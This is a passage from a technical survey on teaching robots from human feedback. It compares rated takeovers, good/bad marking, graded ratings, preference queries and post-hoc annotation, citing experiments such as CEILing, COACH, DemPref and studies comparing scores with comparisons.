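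The gap may be partly because a rating can provide many more comparisons than the single one from a preference query. A rated takeover can be compared with every tolerated stretch recorded at the same threshold or a lower one, so 2,200 takeovers and as many tolerated stretches could give up to 4.8 million pairs. Much of the information in those pairs overlaps, but they require no extra work from the operator. Choosing the preference questions better might also have narrowed the gap.

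Further tests on Highway show how much the operators' answers contributed. Each run had a target threshold, which the experimenters raised as the policy improved and which the operators treated only as guidance. When the method used these targets instead of the operators' answers, distance fell from 928 to 706 and terminations rose from 34% to 58%. HG-DAgger's distance was 510, so roughly half of the improvement over it depended on accurate ratings. Some of the improvement came from training on extra runs that nobody supervised, in which every crash automatically received level 4. Without these runs, the distance was 833.

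The noise loss was essential. Without it, distance fell to 381 and 99% of runs terminated, a worse result than HG-DAgger's. Using the noise loss without the comparisons also gave a distance of 381. Ratings alone therefore did not produce a usable cost function, even with thousands of takeovers.

The argument for asking about lateness depends on the claim that late takeovers teach less. Zhu and colleagues tested this on Humanoid, a simulated walking figure too complex for a person to steer, so a trained policy served as the expert. It took over when the learner's actions differed enough from its own. Trained on three datasets of equal size, HG-DAgger earned a reward of 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long ones. On data with long delays and only 150 takeovers, Learning from Delayed Interventions reached 3,863, compared with 3,739 for preference queries and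 3,344 for HG-DAgger. The difference between the first two is well within one standard deviation. The simulated expert also reported its threshold exactly, so this test can't show how well the method works with human ratings.

All the evidence comes from simulation, and Zhu and colleagues don't report how many people supervised the cars. That number matters because the rule compares stretches across runs. If one operator's level 2 is another's level 3, pooling their data will produce false comparisons.

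### Marking behavior without taking over

When operators rate only their takeovers, the stretches of robot behavior they tolerated remain unrated. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues, 2022) presents a method called CEILing (Corrective and Evaluative Interactive Learning) that lets the operator mark those stretches while the robot works. The operator can steer the robot arm with a gamepad, and the system adds this input to the robot's own movement. The operator can also press a button to mark the behavior as bad. The mark applies to every following step until the operator presses the button again.

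Each recorded step enters the training loss with a weight $q$:

$$L(s,a) = -\,q\,\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s), \qquad q=\begin{cases}1 & \text{for uncorrected steps that the operator did not mark}\\ 0 & \text{for steps that the operator marked as bad}\\ \rho & \text{for corrected steps.}\end{cases}$$

This is ordinary imitation of whatever the robot did, including its unassisted actions, except that marked steps are left out and corrections get more weight. The factor $\rho$ is the number of uncorrected steps divided by the number of corrected ones. If the operator corrects 20% of the steps, $\rho$ is 4, and the corrected steps have the same total weight as the uncorrected ones.

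Two earlier methods fit the same formula. HG-DAgger gives every uncorrected step a weight of 0. Intervention Weighted Regression gives every uncorrected step a weight of 1, on the assumption that the operator corrects whatever goes wrong. CEILing lets the operator choose between these weights from moment to moment.

The button is meant to mark behavior that has gone wrong and that the operator can't easily put right, for example because the robot has pushed an object off the table or its joints have reached a position from which it can't carry out the command. The takeover record mixes such failures with behavior the operator was happy to allow, and the button separates them. But the button does not grade the acceptable behavior. The default weight is 1, so the tolerated stretches with costs 1, 3 and 5 all count as equally good examples to imitate, and so does anything the operator failed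 to notice.

Twelve people used the method to train a simulated arm on four tasks, such as closing a microwave and unplugging a charger. Five people trained each task. Every policy started from 10 demonstrations and then practiced for 100 episodes, which took about 20 minutes. Chisari and colleagues then trained a real arm on four other tasks and tested each policy 50 times. The average success rates were:

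| Method | What the policy imitates after the demonstrations | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good/bad labels alone | Unmarked behavior | 49% | not tested |
| HG-DAgger | Corrections | 73% | 77% |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | Corrections and all other behavior | 85% | 83% |
| CEILing | Corrections and unmarked behavior | 92% | 88.5% |

In simulation, most of the improvement over HG-DAgger came from keeping the uncorrected behavior. The rating button accounted for the remaining seven points. On the real robot, CEILing succeeded in 177 of 200 trials and Intervention Weighted Regression in 166. The two methods tied at pushing a box and differed by one trial at pulling a plug. Each method produced only one trained policy per task, so the overall difference of 11 trials could be due to chance.

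Marking bad steps with the button takes little effort. People marked 1% to 7% of steps as bad in simulation and no more than 2% on the real robot. Less skilled participants pressed the button more often and gained more from it, which makes sense if it is mainly useful for mistakes the operator can't fix.

Labels without corrections raised the average only to 49%, from 38% with the 10 demonstrations alone. Chisari and colleagues blame imprecise timing and the robot's own mediocre actions, which get into the data when the operator is slow to press the button. The labels probably also added little because approved actions come from the policy itself, so imitating them changes little, as with tolerated behavior in Action Preference Optimization. Approval mainly protects good behavior from being overwritten as training continues on other data. A "bad" label has even less effect, because its weight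 of zero removes the step from training without teaching the policy to avoid it.

Werner, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Interactive Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, replaced the person with a program, which allowed many more tests of this point. Before training, a large language model writes Python code for controlling the arm from a short description of the task. During training, the code proposes a movement at every step. If this movement is less than 20 degrees from the robot's intended movement, the system approves the robot's action and gives it a weight of 1. Otherwise, the code's movement replaces the robot's and gets a higher weight. The system has no label for bad behavior because correcting an action takes the program no more effort than labeling it as bad.

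On CEILing's four simulated tasks, the policies that Werner and colleagues trained with code as the teacher succeeded 85% of the time on average after 100 episodes and 93% after 400. The human-taught policies of Chisari and colleagues had reached 92% after 100. When Werner and colleagues removed the corrections and kept only the approvals, a policy that started from nothing never completed a task, and one that started from 10 demonstrations didn't improve on what it had learned from them. With corrections alone, the policy did about as well as the code, which succeeded 89% of the time when it controlled the arm directly. Adding approvals to the corrections raised the policy's success rate slightly higher. Werner and colleagues think approval helps because it lets the robot keep its own variations that work better than the teacher's.

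An automatic teacher could provide ratings with almost no human effort, but this one needs the exact positions of objects from the simulator. It also teaches harder skills poorly. The robot succeeded at stacking three blocks 36% of the time when the teacher's code controlled it directly, but only 10% after training.

### More than two grades

Good/bad labels, whether from a person or a program, put the stretches with costs 1, 3 and 5 in the same class, so separating those stretches takes a finer scale. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2023) show people one short clip at a time and ask them to grade it, for instance from "very bad" to "very good". The system learns a reward function from the grades, then trains the policy to maximize that reward.

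Let $R$ be the total reward that the learned function predicts for a clip, rescaled so that the worst clip gets 0 and the best gets 1. Each grade $i$ covers a range from $B_i$ to $B_{i+1}$, and the model gives the probability that a person chooses it as

$$P(\text{grade } i) = \frac{e^{-k(R-B_i)(R-B_{i+1})}}{\sum_j e^{-k(R-B_j)(R-B_{j+1})}} .$$

The exponent is positive only when $R$ lies inside the grade's range, and it is largest at the middle of that range. The constant $k$ sets how reliable the rater is assumed to be. With five equal ranges and $k=30$, a clip at $R=0.5$ has a 62% chance of receiving the middle grade and a 19% chance of receiving each neighboring grade. The computer sets the boundaries so that each grade's range contains as many clips as the rater gave that grade. A strict rater who calls few clips "good" therefore gets a narrow range at the top.

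Suppose an operator grades the stretches with costs 1 and 3 as good, the one with cost 5 as fair, and those with costs 7 and 9 as bad. These grades order eight of the ten pairs, including two of the three pairs of tolerated stretches. Grades can also show that two clips are both bad, which a comparison between them can't. For the robot that packs fruit too roughly, a middling grade would reveal a fault that takeovers never would.

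Adding grades to a rating scale can help or hurt. One of the researchers trained a simulated running robot with scales of two to eight grades, three times per scale. Scales of three to seven grades worked better than those of two or eight. With a simulated rater, a finer scale helped one walking robot and hurt another. White and colleagues suspect that people struggle to give a clear meaning to each grade on a long scale. Their study with 20 outside participants didn't test this, because it used only two grades. In that study, ratings taught the robots at least as well as preference queries did in the same amount of time.

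The loss also pulls all clips with the same grade toward the middle of that grade's range. In the example, it would pull the stretches with costs 1 and 3 together, although one is better. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) avoids this by using only the order of the grades. Its method, R4, draws one clip from each grade, ranks the clips by predicted reward and penalizes the squared difference between rank and grade. If clips with grades 1, 2 and 0 get ranks 0, 2 and 1, the loss is $\frac13(1+0+1)=\frac23$. R4 uses a smooth approximation of the ranks, which makes it possible to calculate which way to adjust the reward function. It never compares clips that share a grade, so it neither orders them nor forces them together. If the grades contain no errors, the rater's true reward function is always among the solutions with the lowest loss,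 a guarantee that the loss of White and colleagues lacks.

Eight people tested R4 by giving 100 ratings for one or both of two simulated robots. They could use as many grades as they liked, and used between 4 and 12. Some gave a particular grade only once, and they often gave different grades to clips that the simulator scored alike. Even so, policies trained on R4's reward functions learned faster and ended up performing better on both tasks than those trained with the earlier loss.

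None of these raters was supervising a robot that could do damage. They watched recorded or simulated clips and didn't need to be ready to take over. The results therefore show what a robot can learn from ratings, but not whether an operator could give ratings while supervising one.

### Grades that change their meaning

Every method that stores grades assumes that the meaning of a grade doesn't change over time. This assumption caused problems long before researchers combined ratings with takeovers. TAMER, an early framework for training by praise and criticism, treats each grade as a measurement of how good an action is in a given situation. It fits a function to these measurements and picks the action with the highest predicted grade. This works if people grade each action regardless of how well the robot usually performs.

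MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, showed that people's ratings of an action depend on how the learner behaved earlier. They asked online participants to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing certain cells, and to grade each step on a slider from −50 (punishment) to +50 (reward). The dog's behavior was fixed in advance. In the first two rounds it was bad, mediocre or good, depending on the group. In the third round it was mediocre for everyone, so all participants graded the same first step. The average grade for that step was +9.8 among those who had seen a bad dog, −18.3 among those who had seen a mediocre dog, and −10.8 among those who had seen a good dog.

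People seem to grade improvement. MacGlashan and colleagues model this with the advantage function,

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s),$$

where $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ and then following the current policy $\pi$, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the value of following the policy from the start. Applied to the five-stretch example, a robot that usually performs at cost 7 would earn +2 for the stretch with cost 5. Once it usually performs at cost 3, the same stretch would earn −2. A learner that stored both grades as facts about the stretch would have a contradiction in its data.

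Their alternative to TAMER, called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), does not store grades at all. It uses each one immediately to change the policy. If $f$ is the grade and $\eta$ the learning rate, the policy's parameters change by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s),$$

which makes an action more likely after praise and less likely after criticism. As the robot masters a behavior, the trainer can stop praising it without any harm, because a grade of zero changes nothing.

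One of the researchers used both methods to teach five behaviors to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. COACH learned all five in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simple ones but failed at the two that combined several skills, and it tended to forget what it had learned. In one test, the trainer gave the robot many quick rewards for staying still near a ball and then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded this once, it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the earlier burst, so TAMER lowered its estimate for staying still below its estimate for driving forward.

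COACH depends on its own assumption about what a grade means. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) found that COACH can behave suboptimally whether trainers grade the action's immediate reward, its agreement with the target policy, or its advantage. The paper proposed a variant that provably converges in all three cases. COACH also gives up stored ratings, which a system can reuse every time it retrains.

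Grades can drift even when the robot does not improve. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, had 90 people judge 100 clips of a robot arm trying to press a button, then judge the same clips again without being told they were repeats. Half of the participants answered "good" or "bad" and half gave a grade from 0 to 10. Answers shifted significantly between rounds for 15 of the 45 people using good/bad and 27 of the 45 using the 0-to-10 scale. Good/bad answers matched 76% of the time. Grades matched exactly only 25% of the time, but were within two points 78% of the time. Random good/bad answers would match half the time, and random grades would be within two points about 40% of the time.

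People also grade in different ways. Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, asked 36 people to grade a robot's attempts at a card game from 1 to 10. Almost everyone gave full marks for success. For failed attempts, nine people gave credit only for correct cards, seven only for satisfying some of the game's rules, and 20 for both. Simulated learners trained on some of these strategies did significantly better than those trained on others, although all the strategies were reasonable.

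Several remedies exist. Yu and colleagues treat a person's grades as a mixture of two overlapping distributions, one for good behavior and one for bad, and convert each grade into a good/bad label with a degree of confidence. On the button-pressing task, the robot learned better from these labels than from raw grades or plain good/bad answers. *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) uses an adaptive learning rule meant to handle imprecise scores. With moderate random errors added to a simulated teacher's scores, the rule outperformed two other methods on both test tasks, and with larger errors it outperformed them on one. However, random errors are easier to average out than a steady drift. The online version of R4 changes the scale as the robot improves. It starts with several grades for poor attempts, then later merges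 these into one low grade and adds new grades at the top. Kharyal and colleagues tested this only with simulated ratings.

Another option is to tie the grades to events. The scale for rating takeovers already does this in part, because "has already crashed" should mean the same thing in the last week of training as in the first. The meaning of "a minor mistake" is more likely to drift, because an operator who has grown used to a skilled robot may rate a small deviation more harshly than before. Zhu and colleagues use the ratings to track changes in an operator's tolerance, so the ratings must be more stable than the tolerance they measure. Showing operators some of their earlier takeovers again, as Yu and colleagues did with clips, would test this directly.

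## What does comparing two stretches of behavior add?

A grade can change its meaning while a robot learns. A preference query avoids this problem because the operator compares two stretches of behavior directly, without a scale. It can also order two stretches that the operator tolerated, which a takeover can't do. In the five-stretch example, if the operator says that the 1 is better than the 3 and the 3 is better than the 5, the robot knows the order of all three tolerated stretches. One more question gives the order of the 7 and the 9.

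With these answers, the robot can prefer a policy that always behaves at cost 1 to one that always behaves at cost 5, even though neither would ever cause a takeover. The answers don't show how good either policy is, because the Bradley–Terry model depends only on differences, so the answers would be the same if every cost were 100 higher. The takeovers supply a reference point by showing which stretches were bad enough for the human to stop.

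### How much the robot learns from one answer

One bit of information settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities, so a question with two possible answers yields at most 1 bit and a four-level rating at most 2. Five stretches have 120 possible orders, so identifying the right one takes $\log_2 120 \approx 6.9$ bits. With a fixed threshold, the takeovers in the example rule out all but 12 of these orders, which provides 3.3 bits. The other 3.6 must come from another source. Ten stretches have about 3.6 million possible orders, or 21.8 bits, so sorting them by comparisons alone can take 22 answers or more, even if the operator never makes a mistake.

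Real answers yield less than the maximum, because people make mistakes when two stretches are close. Suppose the robot knows that two stretches differ in cost by $\Delta$ and considers either order equally likely. The operator picks the better one with probability $p$, and the answer yields on average

$$I = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p), \qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}} .$$

| Difference in cost | Chance of a correct answer | Information |
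|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.04 bits |
| 2 | 88% | 0.47 bits |
| 3 | 95% | 0.72 bits |
| 4 | 98% | 0.87 bits |

Comparing the stretch of cost 1 with the stretch of cost 5 yields almost twice as much information as comparing it with the stretch of cost 3. Pairs of tolerated stretches with nearly equal costs are the least informative. When the costs differ by 0.5, it takes at least 23 independent answers to collect one bit of information, and an operator who repeats an earlier answer adds little independent evidence.

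Getting such a pair wrong once does little harm, but small faults can add up. Suppose the robot that packs fruit too roughly adds 0.5 to the cost with each piece. If an operator compares two clips of one piece each, one handled roughly and the other gently, the answer yields 0.04 bits. If each clip shows six pieces, the cost difference is 3 and the answer yields 0.72 bits, about 17 times as much for six times the viewing. This assumes that operators judge a clip by its total cost, as in the model, and not by its worst or last moment.

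Richer answers can also get more information from each question. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) describes several formats, including picking the best of many clips, ranking a set, and saying how strongly one prefers a clip. Ranking three clips can yield up to 2.6 bits, enough to order the three tolerated stretches with one question, though the operator has to keep three clips in mind.

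### Choosing which pair to show

Because each answer provides so little information, much of the research is about which questions to ask. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) presents DemPref, a method that starts from demonstrations and then asks preference queries. It assumes that the reward of a trajectory $\xi$ (a complete run of the robot) is a weighted sum of features $\Phi(\xi)$, such as distance to the goal or height above the table. An engineer chooses the features, and the robot learns the weights $\omega$.

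The robot keeps a belief $b(\omega)$, a probability for every possible set of weights. The demonstrations $\xi^D$ determine the first belief:

$$b^0(\omega)\propto P(\omega)\,\exp\Big(\beta\,\omega\cdot\sum_{\xi^D}\Phi(\xi^D)\Big).$$

$P(\omega)$ is the robot's belief about the weights before any feedback, and $\beta$ measures how reliable the demonstrator is. The demonstrations make weights that would give them a high reward more probable. After each preference query, the robot multiplies its belief by the Bradley–Terry probability of the answer it received.

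The next query $Q$ is the one with the highest expected information gain:

$$Q^*=\arg\max_Q\;\big[\,H(q\mid Q,b)-\mathbb E_{\omega}\,H(q\mid \omega,Q)\,\big].$$

$H$ is entropy, or uncertainty in bits, and $q$ is the answer. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the person's own uncertainty when answering, averaged over the weights the person might have. A good question therefore has an answer that the robot can't predict but the person can give easily.

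Suppose that the fruit-packing robot thinks it equally likely that the operator cares only about speed or only about gentleness, and that a clip that is better in the respect that matters has an advantage of 3. Three possible questions then compare as follows:

| Clips shown | Robot's uncertainty | Operator's uncertainty | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical clips | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
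| Fast and gentle, or slow and rough | 0.28 bits | 0.28 bits | 0 |
| Fast and rough, or slow and gentle | 1 bit | 0.28 bits | 0.72 bits |

Volume removal, an older criterion for choosing questions, favors those whose answers the robot considers equally likely, regardless of whether the person can answer them. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a pair of identical clips is among the best possible questions by this criterion. They also let people answer "about equal", which reduced wrong answers from simulated users. This option seems especially useful for tolerated stretches, because the robot can learn from it that a pair is close and probably not worth asking about again.

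In simulation, the robot learned the weights as well from one demonstration and 10 queries as it did from 30 queries alone in a driving task, 35 in a lunar lander task and 20 with a robot arm. But on the arm, where good demonstrations are hard to give, it learned more slowly with three demonstrations than with one.

Fifteen people then taught a real Fetch robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person used two systems, one that learned from five demonstrations and another, DemPref, that learned from one demonstration and 15 queries. The researchers had chosen these numbers so that a simulated teacher would do about equally well with both. The participants judged that the robot did the task better with DemPref, and they preferred to use DemPref again. Many of them had struggled to steer the arm, which probably explains why the demonstrations taught less than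 expected from the simulation. Some robots trained on demonstrations alone avoided the block so strongly that they never tried to reach the goal.

That study still chose its questions by volume removal. A separate study compared volume removal with information gain, with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 on the real arm. Each person answered 15 questions of each kind in random order. People found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks and preferred the resulting behavior on the two simulated ones. The studies with people therefore tested the parts of the method separately. Bıyık and colleagues note that Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021) found that information-gain questions can mislead people into thinking the robot hasn't understood something it has learned.

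### Takeovers in place of demonstrations

Bıyık and colleagues also prove that collecting demonstrations before asking questions yields at least as much information as the reverse order. Let $D$ be the demonstrations, $q^*$ the answers to questions chosen with knowledge of them, and $\tilde q$ the answers to questions chosen without it. Then

$$I(\omega;D,q^*)=I(\omega;D)+I(\omega;q^*\mid D)\;\ge\; I(\omega;D)+I(\omega;\tilde q\mid D)=I(\omega;D,\tilde q).$$

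The demonstrations are equally useful whenever they arrive, and questions chosen with more knowledge are at least as good as those chosen with less. This is certain for a single question, but for a series it also requires that choosing the best next question each time produces the best series. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion does not guarantee this. In their simulations, putting the demonstration first gave a small but consistent advantage.

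The theorem does not establish that the operator should supervise for a while before answering comparison questions, because its proof does not account for how early questions might change later takeovers. How much the robot can learn from a takeover depends on what it was doing at the time, and it behaves differently after learning from a few comparisons. Early questions could lead the robot into new situations where takeovers are more instructive, or could leave so few faults that hardly any takeovers occur.

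The theorem also assumes that the robot has the right model of how people produce their feedback. DemPref models someone who demonstrates a whole run and is more likely to choose runs with higher reward. An operator who takes over, however, has to start from the situation the robot has created. In the recordings of Teegavarapu and colleagues, the human action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. If each correction counts as a comparison between the two actions, it yields between 0.001 and 0.12 bits of information. *ROVE* (2026), a method for humanoid robots, likewise treats takeover recordings as a mixture of good and bad behavior.

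A model made for takeovers would fit better, such as Korkmaz and Bıyık's formula for predicting when an operator steps in. The robot could update its belief with that formula and then choose questions as DemPref does. The theorem still supports learning from any existing log of takeovers before choosing the first question, but it gives no reason to postpone questions until takeovers have stopped.

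### One reward model for three kinds of feedback

DemPref has no way to learn from corrections of part of a run. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, train a single reward model on all three kinds of feedback by turning each of them into comparisons:

- A demonstration counts as better than randomly distorted copies of itself.
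- A correction counts as better than the piece of the robot's path that it replaced, and better than distorted copies of the correction.
- In a preference query, the chosen path counts as better than the rejected one.

The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of each judgment, and the training loss is the sum of the losses for all three kinds of judgment, $\mathcal L=\mathcal L_D+\mathcal L_C+\mathcal L_Q$. The reward model is a neural network that takes the robot's situation directly as input, so nobody has to list the features in advance. Three of these networks train on the same data. To find a good question, the system searches for two paths that the networks each rank confidently but differently.

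The distorted copies provide many comparisons without extra work, but they rely on the strong assumption that the operator's original motion is better than the copies. If the operator takes over in haste and swings the arm too wide, the system learns that the wide swing was better than a slightly narrower copy.

The clearest evidence that comparisons help comes from a simulation in which every version of the method received six inputs. Two demonstrations, two corrections and two preference answers gave better results than any mix of only one or two kinds. That includes three demonstrations with three corrections, so replacing one of each with two comparisons helped. Corrections still seem to have contributed most. Among the versions without all three kinds, those that used corrections alone or with demonstrations did best. Mehta and Losey attribute this to timing, since each correction responds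 to what the robot has just learned. The 15 simulated teachers knew exactly what they wanted, so their answers were more consistent than people's are likely to be.

Fifteen people also taught a real robot arm, five on each of three tasks: carrying a cup close to the table, keeping away from the person, and scooping and pouring. Each person used four learning methods, again with six inputs per method. The unified method came closer to the ideal path than two of the others on every task, and closer than all three on keeping away from the person. Participants also rated it the best learner, but they didn't find it easier to use and didn't significantly prefer it to behavioral cloning with human corrections. This study had no version without the preference queries, so it doesn't show how much they contributed.

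### When more answers make the robot worse

Mehta and Losey also compared their neural network with DemPref, using 500 simulated people who each gave one demonstration and answered 10 questions. Three features mattered to these people: the arm's distance from a bowl, its height above the table and its distance from a ball. When DemPref knew all three features, it learned better than the neural network. When one was missing, DemPref got worse as the people answered more questions, and the neural network overtook it.

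Suppose the missing feature is distance from the ball, and a person chooses the path that stays clear of it. If that path is also higher, the robot concludes that the person likes height. Each further answer of this kind makes it more certain of the wrong explanation. Calculating the expected gain in bits doesn't prevent this, because the robot uses its own model to do so. An answer worth 0.72 bits under that model can mislead the robot if the model leaves out what the person cares about. The grocery robot would have the same problem if its features included speed and position but not the force on the fruit.

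A neural network avoids the fixed list but needs more data. Mehta and Losey found that choosing its questions by information gain worked better than choosing them at random, and that both worked better than using the demonstration alone. Another remedy is to learn the features from people. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) had 25 people choose videos, sounds and head movements for a small household robot from menus of up to 100 options. The system assumed that the options a person tried out had something in common and that the options they passed over did too, and it learned features that separated the two groups. Another 42 people then ranked robot behaviors, and these features captured their preferences with fewer questions than features learned from the recordings alone. The study did not involve takeovers, and all the behaviors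 were free of errors. A similar approach to tolerated stretches would need some sign of what the operator had noticed.

### Comparing or scoring

An operator with time for a few questions could compare stretches of behavior or grade them. Grades also show which of two stretches is better, but asking for the comparison directly can produce fewer errors. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested both methods on seven tasks with 100 online workers each. On average, half the workers on a task entered numbers, and the rest picked the larger of two quantities. For distances between cities, direct comparisons were wrong 17% of the time, while comparisons derived from the workers' numbers were wrong 46% of the time. The error rates were 6% and 18% for the areas of circles, and 40% and 46% for counts of spelling mistakes. Comparing gave fewer errors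 on all seven tasks, so people evidently don't compare two things by scoring each one first.

Fewer errors per answer still don't settle the matter, because a score can contain more information. Shah and colleagues therefore derived the error that remains after $n$ answers about $d$ items. If $\sigma_c$ is the noise in scores and $\sigma_o$ the noise in comparisons, the average squared error per item is

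$$\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}\ \text{ for scores,}\qquad\text{and between }\ 0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}\ \text{ and }\ \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}\ \text{ for comparisons.}$$

These results hold for large $n$ and the best possible method of estimation. Both errors shrink at the same rate, so the better choice depends on the noise, not on the number of questions the operator answers. The factor $\kappa$ is at most 1/4 and shrinks as the items get further apart relative to the noise. Comparing very different items reveals their order but little about how far apart they are. For example, under the Bradley–Terry model, the operator prefers a stretch with cost 1 to one with cost 5 in 98% of cases, and to one with cost 9 in nearly all cases. It would take dozens of answers to notice that the second difference is larger.

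The bounds are too wide to decide most practical cases. Even with $\kappa$ at its maximum, they guarantee an advantage for comparing only if scores are about nine times as noisy as comparisons. If the items' qualities range from one unit of comparison noise below average to one above, the required ratio is about 100. Shah and colleagues recommend measuring the noise of both methods on a few items with known answers. Nobody knows the true quality of a stretch of robot behavior, so a researcher would instead have to measure how often operators contradict themselves.

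Their own data fit the general pattern. With five workers per method, comparisons had about half the squared error of scores for city distances (0.168 against 0.330) and about the same error for spelling mistakes (0.358 against 0.350). Comparisons also recovered the order of the items better than scores did on all three tasks analyzed. A robot choosing among tolerated stretches of behavior mainly needs their order, which favors comparisons.

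The choice of pairs also affects the bound on the total error. The bound grows with the square of the number of items if the comparisons link all the items well, but at least with the cube if the items fall into two groups connected by a single pair. An operator who compares stretches only within the same week of training would create separate groups. A few comparisons between early and late behavior would connect them, and each stretch needs to be compared with only a handful of others.

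Operators can use more than one method. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) fits ratings and comparisons with one model by treating each rating as a comparison with an imaginary item at a neutral level. Ratings separate the best items poorly because all of them are compared with the same reference point. Takeovers have the same weakness, with the intervention threshold as the reference point.

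Their solution is to collect ratings first and then compare mainly the items that scored well. They tested it on 100 artificial items, with no human participants, and counted each comparison as eight ratings against the budget. With the largest budget, a measure of accuracy that gives most weight to the best items rose from about 0.6 with either method alone to over 0.9 with both. Any split that gave each method at least 10% of the budget worked about equally well. But that budget would allow 1,000 ratings of every item, far more than an operator could give.

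A small example also supports the idea. Suppose an operator grades ten stretches on a four-level scale without mistakes and spreads the grades as evenly as possible. The grades order 37 of the 45 pairs, and at most eight comparisons settle the rest. The operator therefore gives at most 18 answers, while comparisons alone can require 22 or more.

### Takeovers and comparisons together

Robot studies from 2025 and 2026 that combine takeovers with comparisons made by people seem to be rare. Several studies with "preference" in their titles, including *OHP-RL* and those by Cai and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues, infer the preferences from takeovers. They never pair two stretches that the robot performed alone and the operator tolerated, so they don't directly compare the 1, the 3 and the 5.

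One of the few exceptions is the preference-query baseline that did worse than rated takeovers in Zhu and colleagues' driving tests. It chose its questions by disagreement between policies, which shows where the robot is uncertain but not whether the operator would find the question easy. Choosing questions by information gain, and using the takeover record as well, could avoid pairs that the takeovers had already ranked and focus on stretches that the operator had tolerated but could easily tell apart.

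## What can be gained by reviewing tolerated behavior afterwards?

Once the robot has stopped, a reviewer can replay the recording, pause it and compare two stretches of behavior side by side, which an operator who has to be ready to take over can't do. In the five-stretch example, the reviewer might decide that the stretch with cost 5 was barely acceptable, and the operator might admit to having missed the stretch with cost 3. The reviewer also knows how the run ended. Post-hoc annotation can produce ratings and comparisons like those already described, including severity ratings for takeovers, and it makes several other kinds of feedback practical.

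### Marks and curves

The simplest method is to mark portions of a recording as good or bad. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa, 2021) describes a 2018 system by Cui and Niekum that builds a reward function from such marks, with a setting for how much to trust them. The button in CEILing produces similar labels while the robot is moving, but Chisari and colleagues blamed some of its weakness on imprecise timing. A reviewer who can pause the recording should be able to mark the start and end of each portion more accurately.

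In reward sketching, a person draws a curve over the video that rises as the robot gets closer to completing the task and falls as it gets further away. Marks only sort moments into two classes, but a curve also ranks the moments within each class. A curve with 200 points ranks up to 19,900 pairs of moments, though most of these pairs are redundant.

Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, used the sketches to train a reward model. The model then labeled all the robot data they had recorded, including data from other tasks, so people had to annotate only part of it. Policies learned from these labels without any further robot runs, and some outperformed human operators. But the grocery robot that handles fruit too roughly would still get full marks on a curve that tracks progress, because the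 fruit ends up in the bag. Someone would have to draw a curve for gentleness to reveal the fault.

### Showing a better action

The robot can learn from a mark or a low point on a curve that a stretch was poor, but not what to do instead. It can learn both from a corrective demonstration. Unlike a takeover, a corrective demonstration can start from an ordinary situation in which the operator saw no need to act. For the grocery robot, the operator could demonstrate a lighter grip, starting just before the gripper closes. The robot can imitate this movement and also learn that it was better than its own.

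One way to collect such a demonstration is to restore the scene and control the robot from there, as operators do in *FlowPRO* after an error. This takes work, and some scenes can't be restored. The alternative is to label the recorded situation with the right action without carrying it out, as DAgger originally required of its expert. Because people steer by feedback, someone naming the steering angle for a still image may get the direction right but the amount wrong, and they won't see the mistake because the action isn't carried out. With a robot arm, the person has to specify the movement of several joints at once. Even demonstrations that people carry out may not reflect their skill. Schmittle and colleagues cite a study by Muxfeldt and colleagues in which people's skill at assembling parts by hand barely correlated with their skill at guiding a robot arm through the same job.

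Schmittle and colleagues therefore propose a "meta-algorithm" that can also learn from vaguer corrections. Let $\bar\Delta_t(a)$ be the teacher's true loss for action $a$ at step $t$, which the robot never sees. The robot converts each correction into a substitute loss $\Delta_t(a)$, which might be 0 for an action the teacher pointed out and 100 for every other action. Let $a_t$ be the action that the robot chose, $\hat a_t$ the best action according to the substitute loss, and $a_t^*$ the action the teacher would like best. The method assumes that

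$$\Delta_t(a_t)-\Delta_t(\hat a_t)\;\ge\;\bar\Delta_t(a_t)-\bar\Delta_t(\hat a_t)\;\ge\;\alpha\,\big[\bar\Delta_t(a_t)-\bar\Delta_t(a_t^*)\big].$$

The left inequality means that the substitute loss never understates how much better the suggested action is. The right one means that switching to the suggested action achieves at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the possible improvement. If both hold, and the policy is flexible enough to fit the corrections, the robot's total shortfall over $T$ steps grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}/\alpha$, so the average shortfall per step shrinks toward zero. If $\alpha$ is 0.25 instead of 1, guaranteeing the same average shortfall takes 16 times as many steps.

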